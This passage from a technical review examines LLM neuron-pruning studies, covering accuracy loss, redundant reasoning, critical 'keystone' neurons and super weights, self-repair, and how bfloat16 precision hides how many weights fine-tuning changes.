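Here μᵢ is the average size of the neuron's activation, ignoring its sign, and σᵢ is how much that average varies from prompt to prompt. The researchers deleted the neurons with the lowest scores, the same number in every layer, and tested the maths models on GSM8K and the programming models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They then fine-tuned the pruned models with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the existing ones. In the table, the number before each arrow is the accuracy after pruning and the number after it is the accuracy after fine-tuning, both in per cent:

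| Neurons deleted | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 47.6 → 48.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 → 92.6 | 82.1 → 82.2 | 79.3 → 82.3 | 45.1 → 50.6 |
| 15% | 89.2 → 90.3 | 76.5 → 78.7 | 74.4 → 82.9 | 38.4 → 51.2 |
| 20% | 85.7 → 88.3 | 68.9 → 74.4 | 65.9 → 78.1 | 32.9 → 44.5 |
| 25% | 82.9 → 86.1 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 59.8 → 78.1 | 22.0 → 43.3 |
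| 30% | 68.7 → 80.6 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 51.2 → 72.0 | 19.5 → 32.3 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues report that accuracy falls more steeply once 15 to 20 per cent of neurons have been removed. This fits the larger programming model, but not all four models. The larger maths model lost 9 points of accuracy over the first 20 per cent of its neurons and then 14 points between 25 and 30 per cent. The smaller programming model lost 15 points, or 25 problems, with the first 5 per cent. It seems safer to conclude that removing about a tenth of the 7B models' neurons lowers accuracy by two to six points, and that how many more can be removed depends on the task.

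Deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting the lowest-scoring ones in every model and at every pruning level, with two different random draws. The score therefore finds neurons that the task needs less. But deleting them changed the models' answers on conversation and passage questions more than random deletion did, so most of these neurons are redundant only for mathematics or programming.

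The score may also understate how many neurons can be removed without harming a task, because it measures the difference between a neuron's activation on the task and on other text, not how much the model uses the neuron. Siam and colleagues give the example of one neuron with an average activation of 0.5 on the task and 0.8 on other text, and another with 0.1 and 0.4. If both vary equally, they get the same score, although the model uses the first far more on the task. A ranking that also considered how much the model uses each neuron might allow more deletions before accuracy fell.

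The larger maths model began failing to stop before its accuracy suffered. With 15 per cent of its neurons removed, it still solved 89 per cent of the problems, but in 17 per cent of cases it repeated symbols or phrases until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. With 30 per cent removed, this happened in 99.7 per cent of cases. The model often gave a complete and correct solution before it started to repeat itself, and Siam and colleagues counted those answers as right. A user could cut off the repetition automatically, as they point out, but the accuracy score alone would not reveal the problem.

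Deleting neurons had a moderate benefit. Removing 35 per cent of a 7B model's neurons cut its memory use from 14.3 to 10.6 gigabytes and raised its speed from 36 to about 43 tokens per second.

### Retraining the neurons that remain

Fine-tuning restored much of the lost accuracy. With 35 per cent of their neurons removed, the four models regained between 16 and 29 points. Siam and colleagues didn't fine-tune the unpruned models for comparison, so the extra training itself could explain the gain. But the models that had lost only 5 per cent of their neurons gained at most 1.2 points from the same training, which suggests that most of the improvement at higher pruning levels was recovery. Fine-tuning also reduced endless repetition in the larger maths model, from 99.7 to 22.8 per cent with 30 per cent of its neurons removed.

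When a model recovers in this way, removing the neurons harmed its performance at first, and the remaining neurons then learned to compensate. This shows that the deleted neurons were replaceable, which is a weaker property than being redundant and is true of many more neurons.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, alternated between small deletions and retraining. In each round they removed the neurons least active on mathematical text and trained the model on worked solutions. By the end, they had removed the last two layers of Llama3-8B and 7,000 of the 14,336 neurons in each remaining layer. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.7 to 52.5 per cent. When they made all the deletions in one step and then retrained, it fell to 44.6 per cent.

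The near-total recovery is partly an effect of the training data. The researchers trained the pruned model on two collections totalling 1.25 million maths problems, but did not give the original model this training. In the same experiment with Gemma2-9B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70.0 to 77.6 per cent in the early rounds, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the fine-tuning, then fell to 70.6 per cent. The final model matched the original but scored 7 points below a larger version from an earlier round. The comparison with one-step pruning doesn't have this problem, because both versions had the same training data.

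Gradual pruning mattered even more when Zhao and colleagues retrained a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of showing the model how to solve the problem. With gradual pruning, Qwen2.5-7B went from 85.7 to 84.9 per cent on GSM8K. After one-step pruning, it scored zero and stayed there. A likely reason is that the badly damaged model often produced incoherent text, and a model that never gets an answer right receives no reward to learn from.

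### Redundant neurons and redundant reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can also lose efficiency without losing much accuracy. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, deleted 22.9 per cent of the neurons in each layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They started with a common importance score, the average size of a neuron's output weights times the typical size of its activation:

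$$s_i=\Big(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}|d_{i,j}|\Big)\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{i,t}^2}$$

Here D is the width of the residual stream, dᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th number in the neuron's output vector, and T is the number of tokens used for scoring. The score estimates how much the block's output would change if the neuron were removed.

Deleting the neurons with the lowest scores reduced accuracy on GSM8K by only 1.9 points, but the average chain of thought grew from 386 to 799 tokens. Nearly all the extra tokens were in solutions that the model completed. The pruned model uses about 0.82 times as much computation per token as the original, so it would use about 1.7 times as much in total on these problems. By the usual definition, the deleted neurons are close to redundant for GSM8K, but deleting them would not save computation on this task.

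Jing and colleagues distinguish redundant neurons, which the model hardly uses, from neurons that are especially active during redundant reasoning. They define redundant reasoning as the part of a correct solution that exceeds the length of a shorter correct solution to the same problem. Ordinary pruning tends to keep neurons of the second kind because they are active when the model reasons and so get a good score.

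To find them, the researchers paired a long and a short correct solution to each problem and compared each neuron's mean squared activation M on the two:

$$r_i=\frac{M_i^{\text{long}}}{M_i^{\text{short}}}$$

If 40 per cent of a long solution is redundant, and a neuron's mean squared activation is 1.5 times as high there as in the rest, the ratio is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Since tokens late in a text may activate neurons differently, the researchers compared tokens at similar positions. A neuron became a candidate for deletion if its ratio was above 1.1 and the difference was clear across problems. The researchers protected the 30 per cent of neurons with the highest importance scores and any that seemed to matter for ending a solution. Candidates could make up at most a fifth of the neurons deleted from each layer.

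This changed only 6,456 of the 121,464 deletions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the average number of tokens in the chain of thought:

| Test | Original model | Ordinary pruning | With redundant-reasoning neurons deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 87.6; 386 | 85.7; 799 | 85.7; 735 |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 92.9; 3,274 | 89.8; 3,780 | 89.4; 3,671 |
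| AIME 2024 (competition) | 55.8; 12,781 | 42.3; 16,497 | 41.9; 16,337 |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 43.1; 14,318 | 28.8; 17,321 | 29.8; 17,416 |

The new method saved 8 per cent of the tokens on GSM8K, 3 per cent on MATH-500 and almost none on the competition problems. The saving grew when Jing and colleagues then trained the models to prefer short correct solutions. After this training, the model pruned by the new method needed 217 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 277 for the ordinary pruned model. But the original model needed only 141 after the same kind of training.

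The saving may not come from the contrast between long and short solutions. Most of the newly deleted neurons were near the middle of the importance ranking, and the researchers didn't compare them with random neurons from the same part of it. They also trained each version only once. The neurons don't seem to have an obvious function either. Of the 224 with the clearest difference, about a quarter responded strongly to words such as "Wait", which models often use when they start to reconsider, but most were more active throughout the long solutions. Some of this reasoning may not be redundant, since checking an answer wastes tokens only if the answer was right.

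The pruning threshold also depends heavily on the test. The same deletion lowered scores by 1.9 points on the school problems in GSM8K and by 14 points on the two AIME competition tests together. Someone who tested only on school problems would conclude that the model could lose nearly a quarter of its neurons with little effect.

The result also depends on the text used to score the neurons. Jing and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers removed neurons containing a quarter of Qwen3-8B's parameters. When they scored the neurons on prompts alone, accuracy on AIME fell from 61.4 to 2.2 per cent. When they used the model's own responses, giving more weight to the places where pruning did most damage, it fell to 25.7 per cent. Siam and colleagues scored their neurons on prompts alone, so neurons that help to write and finish a solution would have received low scores. This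 may be one reason their pruned models so often failed to stop.

### Choosing again as the text changes

A mask can also be kept for a stretch of tokens, which is a middle option between deleting neurons permanently and deciding which to skip at each token. After their fixed masks failed, Tyagi and colleagues developed a method that chooses the neurons with the largest squared activations over a stretch of text. It then monitors the output of the last attention layer and chooses again if that output moves far enough from its value when the mask was made. On long documents, the method chose again only about 100 times per 100,000 tokens, so one set of neurons could usually be used for hundreds of tokens.

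With half the neurons masked, the model's writing was closer to the full model's with the renewed mask than with a fixed one, scoring 0.92 rather than 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the same content. Results were much worse with 70 per cent masked. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 66.6 to 34.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and from 56.7 to 29.4 per cent on medical questions. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. An earlier method that also chooses neurons while the model is running scored 25.2 per cent on MMLU, about the same as guessing, so outperforming it is weak evidence that a model can spare 70 per cent of its neurons.

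Tigges and colleagues switched off far more neurons and reported far less damage, partly because they chose which neurons to keep separately for each token. They also used a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which a router chooses the feed-forward blocks, or experts, for each token, so most neurons are already skipped before any are switched off. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in each layer, and Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations, or 7.8 per cent. They cite the small rise in loss as evidence that neurons are good units for interpreting a model.

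*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and pointed out that the 7.8 per cent excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If its neurons are counted too, the model kept about 18 per cent of those that were active. (This implies a shared expert of about 500 neurons, since 820 out of 4,596 is 18 per cent.) When the team ranked all the active neurons together, so that the shared expert's weak activations could be removed too, the model needed 12 per cent to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. That is probably the fairest figure for this model, and it still means that the model can skip 88 per cent of the neurons left active after routing.

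The replication also shows that a mixture-of-experts model is not a good guide to others. The team fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and looked for the smallest share of neurons that each model could keep. Among the Gemma 3 models, which have no experts, it was 37.9 per cent in the smallest and 21.5 per cent in the largest. So larger models can skip a larger share of their neurons, and the same was true in the three other families of this kind. The number of neurons they need on each token nevertheless goes up:

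| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100-fold | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23-fold | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest but needs a smaller share of them (21.5% rather than 37.9%), so the number it needs is about 20 times as large. Whether the larger model counts as sparser depends on which measure is used. The share matters for running a model with less compute, because it shows how much work the model could avoid, while the number matters for explaining a prediction neuron by neuron, which would mean explaining 286,000 neurons for one token.

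inneratom-ai also looked at why neurons inside experts seem so selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, the team sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens first. The team has not yet done this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

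### What a small rise in average loss can hide

A 2.9 per cent rise in loss is an average over all tokens, so it can include much larger increases on a few of them. For a model with a loss of 2 per token, it means an average increase of 0.058, which raises perplexity by about 6 per cent. Over 1,000 tokens, the increases add up to 58. If they are spread evenly, each token becomes slightly less likely and nobody would notice. The total would be the same if the loss stayed unchanged on 990 tokens and rose by 5.8 on each of the other ten, making each of those ten about 330 times less likely. If the ten were names, dates or the results of calculations, the model would have lost most of the information that made the text useful.

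To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to look at the loss on each token, not just the average. The damage is plausibly uneven, because the rest of the text gives the model a lot of help in predicting common words, while a rare name may depend on a few weak activations.

Researchers also normally measure a model's loss on text it did not write. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so a bad prediction does not affect later ones. When a model generates text, it has to continue from its own mistakes. The endless repetition that Siam and colleagues saw and the longer chains of thought that Jing and colleagues measured both arise this way, so a test of average loss could miss them.

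### Deleting neurons can raise accuracy

Some neurons seem to harm a model's performance. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, improved models' results on multiple-choice tests by deleting neurons with high importance scores. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron supports the model's preferred answer, whether or not that answer is right. They deleted between 5 and 40 per cent of the highest-scoring neurons in a single layer. Ten example questions were enough to compute the scores and choose the layer and percentage.

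The researchers deleted a neuron by setting its gate weights to zero. This is the same as masking it, because SiLU(0) is 0, so the neuron's activation is 0 whatever its other input weights are. Even 40 per cent of one layer's neurons is only about 1.25 per cent of all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

The accuracy of the instruction-tuned version of that model changed as follows, in per cent:

| Test | Original model | Random neurons deleted | High-scoring neurons deleted |
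|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 75.2 | 75.2 | 82.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 92.1 |
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 63.5 | 63.5 | 66.8 |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 88.8 | 88.8 | 95.2 |

The researchers used ten questions to choose among 256 settings (32 layers times eight percentages), so some settings would look good by luck. But they measured the final accuracy on separate test questions, and when they repeated the procedure on BoolQ with five different sets of ten questions, accuracy was always close to 83 per cent. Luck therefore doesn't explain the gain, but it is harder to say how much of the gain depends on which neurons they deleted, because a random mask is a fair comparison only if its setting is also chosen as the best of 256.

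Ali and colleagues believe that these neurons implement shortcuts, such as associating a keyword with an answer, and that without them the model has to rely on more general reasoning. A simpler possibility, at least for BoolQ, is that removing the neurons corrects a bias towards answering "yes". For example, a model with this bias might correctly answer all 60 questions whose answer is "yes" but only 15 of 40 whose answer is "no", scoring 75 per cent. Deleting a few neurons that promote the word "yes" might change those counts to 57 and 25, raising the score to 82 per cent without improving the model's understanding of the passages. Chen, Dejl and Toni searched for neurons by subject and found that some promote option letters whatever the question is about.

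One could test this by looking at the two kinds of question separately, or by asking the model to answer in its own words. Ali and colleagues tested the pruned models only on multiple-choice questions, and chose a new set of neurons for each test. Their results therefore show that some neurons harm performance on a particular test in a particular format, but not that a model would perform better in general without them.

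Multiple-choice tests are also a lenient measure of damage, because the model only has to rank a few given answers or produce a single word. They don't show whether it would go wrong partway through a longer solution or how long it would keep writing. After Siam and colleagues removed 30 per cent of the larger maths model's neurons, it could hardly ever finish a text, but that would not stop it from answering "yes" or "no" correctly.

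## Why can most neurons go when a handful cannot?

Siam and colleagues deleted a tenth of the neurons in their 7B models and lost only two to six points of accuracy. Yet other researchers have made models of about that size useless by switching off fewer than a hundred units. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, ran both kinds of test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They call every row or column of the attention and feed-forward matrices a neuron, so they count 1,245,184 neurons in a model with 458,752 hidden units. They switched off growing numbers of these units at random and, separately, 90 that they call "keystone neurons":

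| Units switched off | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.1% at random | 70.5 | 47.8 | 12.0 |
| 1% at random | 49.7 | 13.0 | 19.0 |
| 3% at random | 21.4 | 0 | 142 |
| 10% at random | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |
| 90 keystone neurons (0.0072%) | 0 | 0 | 522 |

Masking random neurons is therefore harmless only when few are masked. Siam and colleagues could remove a tenth of the neurons because they chose the ones their tasks needed least. Even so, it took about 1,600 times as many random neurons as keystone neurons to bring every score to zero.

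### The smallest set that breaks a model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for the fewest units whose removal ruins a model's language. They added random noise to the embeddings of a short text a hundred times and ranked units by how much their activations changed on average. They then masked the top unit, the top two, and so on until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

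Masking between 3 and 45 units was enough to damage a model, but the amount of damage varied enormously. Masking 45 units in Qwen2.5-32B raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101, while masking three in Qwen2.5-72B raised it from 10.2 to 22,400. In Gemma-7B, masking three units raised it from 10 to 6 × 10²¹. (The paper's abstract attributes this last result to a 72B model.) A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, at most a few hundred thousand, so the masked Gemma-7B was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

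Most of these critical units are in the down matrices of the first and last few layers. They seem to be outputs of the matrix, not hidden units, so each would be one coordinate of what a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. The paper's claim that they make up a few hundred-millionths of all neurons is hard to interpret, because it implies that Llama-3-8B has 226 million neurons.

Other ways of choosing units did far less damage. In three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 units at random, by activation or by gradient, and perplexity rose only modestly. In smaller models they also compared the critical units with the top-ranked units in other matrices:

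| Model | Perplexity, nothing masked | 3 or 4 critical units masked | Top 1,000 gate and up units masked | Top 1,000 attention units masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.2 | 1,730,000 | 43 | 109 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.9 | 1,590,000 | 307 | 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 387,000 | 498 | 15 |

Qin and colleagues describe the damage from the gate and up matrices as mild, but the resulting perplexity of 498 is 37 times the starting value and well past their own threshold for collapse. The down matrix differs in how few units it takes to cause a collapse.

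The critical units can also compensate for one another, like the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking any one of the four critical units left perplexity at 18.5 or below, and masking any three left it below 25, but masking all four raised it above a million.

### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues looked for units that are active whatever the model is doing. They used four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and arithmetic in Chinese, and kept the units that were among the most active in their matrix on all four. They then masked a growing share of these units until the model failed. Since this test determines the size of the group, the model is expected to fail when the whole group is masked. The group's small size and its consistency across prompts are more informative. It made up under 0.2 per cent of units in all but one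 model, and the average overlap across five sets of prompts was between 74 and 97 per cent, depending on the model.

Most keystone neurons seem to form in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In the Llama 3 and Qwen families, the base model and the version trained to follow instructions largely share them, although in Gemma 3 many differ. Qin and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-72B. Masking the instruction-tuned model's three critical units in the base model raised perplexity from 5.5 to over 51,000.

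The model also needs these units to have roughly the right values. Scaling the outputs of keystone neurons slightly up or down hurt two Qwen2.5 models much more than scaling those of random units. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fixing each keystone neuron at its average activation was as bad as setting it to zero. Ji and colleagues conclude that the units do not simply supply a constant. However, a unit with one very large value at the start of a text and ordinary values afterwards would give the same result, because no single constant is right for every token.

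Qwen3-8B could still predict text well with its keystone neurons off, so "collapse" is too strong a word for at least one of the models tested. It scored zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 when random units were turned off. Its zero on MMLU is far below the score for guessing, which suggests that it failed to give usable answers, perhaps because it could no longer follow the required format or finish a response.

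### Super weights and very large activations

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already shown an even more extreme case, in which removing a single weight can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. These "super weights" are in the down matrix, where each weight connects one hidden unit to one coordinate of the residual stream. If a hidden unit has an activation of 150 and the weight is 2, that one connection adds 300 to a coordinate whose neighbours may all be below 1. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary for general readers, calls the resulting spikes "super activations".

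One could remove this spike by deleting the weight, deleting the hidden unit or masking the output coordinate, so researchers who count different things as neurons may be finding the same spike.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on easy science questions fell much less, from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, so multiple-choice accuracy again understated severe damage. They also ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time.

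They deleted the largest weights in five further models and saw no effect, which they take to mean that not every model depends on super weights. But a large weight produces a spike only if its hidden unit is also very active, so a search by size alone could easily miss the weights that matter. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the five models, Qin and colleagues searched by activation changes and found 11 units whose removal raised perplexity from 12 to 401.

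Subramanian and colleagues connect super weights to "massive activations", which Sun and colleagues described in 2024 as very large values that appear in fixed places and hardly depend on the text. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* reports that the vectors of some tokens grow abruptly at one layer and shrink abruptly at another. If a few early units create the large values and a few late ones remove them, that would explain why critical units cluster at both ends of the network. Mixture-of-experts models seem to have a counterpart, since *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that the whole model depends on very few experts.

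### What the large values seem to do

A value that is nearly the same for every text cannot say much about any particular text. A clue to what it does instead comes from an experiment in which Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the critical units by different factors and measured perplexity:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
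| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 (masked) | 3,850,000 | 21,948 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 26 | 126 |

Reversing the values did far less harm than removing them, so their size seems to matter more than their sign. The likely reason is normalisation. Before each attention and feed-forward block, these models divide the residual stream vector by its typical size (and then apply a fixed weight to each coordinate):

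$$\mathrm{norm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}x_j^2}}$$

Suppose that four of a token's 4,096 coordinates are 300 and the rest are about 0.5. The four large ones determine almost the whole denominator. Removing one makes the ordinary coordinates 1.15 times as large after the division. Removing three makes them twice as large, and removing all four makes them 19 times as large. Halving all four has the same effect as removing three, and reversing their signs does not change the denominator. This is close to the experimental pattern, in which a model tolerated losing three of four critical units, or having all four halved, but not losing all four.

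Qin and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They removed normalisation from Llama-3.2-1B one layer at a time and the collapse persisted, but the other layers were still normalising. They also reject the idea that the units are merely outliers in scale, because the results were the same at higher numerical precision. This rules out rounding errors, but the collapse could still depend on the size of the values. The large values may also play a role in attention. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token when nothing else is relevant, a pattern known as an attention sink, and Qin and colleagues suggest that critical units may be connected with it.

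### Why other losses are absorbed

A random mask rarely removes every unit in a critical combination. If a model breaks only when it loses four particular units, masking a random tenth of its units will remove all four about once in 10,000 tries. Most other units contribute little on a given token, and some can be replaced by others that serve the same function, as with the degenerate knowledge neurons described by Chen, Cao and colleagues.

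Self-repair hides part of the remaining loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures it for single attention heads by comparing what a head contributes to the answer with what the model loses when the head goes:

1. Run the model on a text and calculate how much the head's output directly adds to the raw score of the correct next token. Say this direct effect is 0.5.
2. Replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, so that its direct effect falls to about zero.
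3. Let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure the correct token's score again. Say it has fallen by only 0.2.
4. Subtract the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the score:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}=-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$$

The remaining components have made up 0.3 of the missing 0.5. Part of such repair comes from normalisation. Removing the head usually makes the final vector slightly smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the correct token's score was 15 and everything grows by 2 per cent, the score gains 0.30 but loses the head's contribution, which would now be 0.51, for a net fall of 0.21. Normalisation accounts for all the repair in this example. The paper estimates that, on average, it offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. The same division that can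 reduce the harm from losing an ordinary component can also make the loss of a very large value disastrous.

Another part comes from neurons that were counteracting the head, as Ahmad and colleagues also found. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last layer that compensated most restored at least a tenth of one head's effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. Different neurons compensate in different texts, so one cannot list them and switch them off too.

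*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that such opposition is normal in many models. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has just written. OLMo 7B did not do this 5 per cent of the way through pretraining but had begun to by 21 per cent. These layers undo less when the previous layer writes less, so weakening a layer also reduces the opposition to it. This cannot fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern.

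Sometimes one attention layer does take over from another, as in the 7B model studied in *The Hydra Effect*. In that model's middle layers, this takeover and the weaker opposition together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units, so its ability to compensate did not come from training with missing units.

Self-repair is noisy enough that removing a head sometimes improves the prediction. It works best for components that add directly to the answer. *The Hydra Effect* reports that removing early layers made the answer much worse. Those layers had contributed almost nothing to the answer directly, but everything later depended on them. The loss of units that set the scale for the rest of the network would be hard to repair for the same reason.

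### Important to everything, specific to nothing

Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France while masking its three critical neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three, at which point more than 30,000 other tokens were more likely. Masking all three also turned the model's answers about Shakespeare, Brazil and 2 + 2 into rows of slashes. Someone who tested only the question about France could have wrongly concluded that the three neurons store that particular fact.

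A comparison with random neurons would not catch the mistake, since removing three random units would have had almost no effect. It can show that the chosen units matter, but not what they matter for. Yu and Ananiadou found that their 300 selected units mattered far more than random ones, but this would also be true if some of the 300 were necessary for every answer, as the "knowledge-general" neurons of Liu and colleagues seem to be.

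Self-repair causes the opposite mistake. If a component contributes 0.5 to an answer but removing it lowers the total by only 0.2, it looks less important than it is, and a component with a complete backup looks irrelevant. So the size of a fall in accuracy does not by itself show where a fact is stored.

Testing two facts against each other would give better evidence. If switching off one set of neurons stops the model from naming France's capital but not *Hamlet*'s author, and switching off another set does the reverse, general damage cannot explain both results. Chen, Dejl and Toni's comparison with unrelated questions partly does this. The model should also still write normal text with either set switched off.

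## How much of a model does fine-tuning change?

Another way to look for the part of a model behind a skill is to compare the model before and after fine-tuning has taught it that skill. If only a small part is different afterwards, the skill might be there. Several well-known results seem to be of this kind, but they support three different claims:

- Fine-tuning changes only a few weights.
- The model needs only a few of the changes.
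- Training only a few weights would have worked as well.

Fine-tuning might change every weight even though a tenth of the changes would be enough. Comparing the model before and after training can test how many weights changed and whether a subset of the changes is enough. But even if a subset is enough, training only those weights from the start might not have worked, and only an experiment with a training mask can test that.

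### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released models from before and after reinforcement learning. It counts a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The paper counts DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, as reinforcement learning. Even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86 per cent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

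Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, so what the paper calls a small subnetwork is not a small set of neurons. If 20 per cent of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B changed and the changes were spread evenly, nearly 2,500 of each neuron's 12,288 weights would be different.

When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds, 60.5 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was still well above chance when the data, the seed and the algorithm were all different (59.1 per cent in one direction, against 23.0). They interpret this as a sign that the pretrained model has a structure that partly carries over from one kind of training to another. But if the same weights tend to change whatever the model is learning, their location is weak evidence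 of where any particular skill is stored.

### What the number format hides

Much of this apparent stability comes from the format in which developers store weights. The usual one, bfloat16, has 16 bits per weight and keeps only eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the size of the weight w:

$$\text{gap}=2^{\,e-7}\quad\text{for}\quad 2^{e}\le |w|<2^{e+1}$$

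A weight near 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (0.0156) and 2⁻⁵ (0.0313), where adjacent storable values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. Weights round to the nearest storable value, so a total change below about 0.00006 leaves the stored weight unchanged.

Reinforcement learning takes much smaller steps than that. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used a typical learning rate of 0.000003. With Adam, the most common optimiser, one step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, so a weight near 0.02 would need about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. A weight near 0.001, where the gaps between bfloat16 values are 16 times smaller, would need only two. In the five models they trained, about 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99 per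 cent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same.

Training usually also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where steps too small to change the bfloat16 weights can add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that each update to a model with 30 billion parameters changed more than 99.4 per cent of the weights in the 32-bit copy, but fewer than 1 per cent of the bfloat16 weights. For Qwen3-8B, *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only 1.27 per cent of the weights that changed in 32 bits also changed in bfloat16.

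These results are for single steps or updates, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the beginning and end of whole training runs, over which small changes can build up. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. That paper and Miahi and Belilovsky's both cite a finding from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are in a 32-bit format.

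Numerical precision has the same effect in supervised fine-tuning. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) trained two small models with 32-bit weights on instructions, Wikipedia articles or code, and at most about 0.001 per cent of the weights stayed the same. In an earlier set of runs, which kept the weights only in bfloat16, 77 to 98 per cent never changed. Without a 32-bit copy, a step too small to change a bfloat16 weight is lost, so small steps cannot add up. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes this loss in models that control robots.

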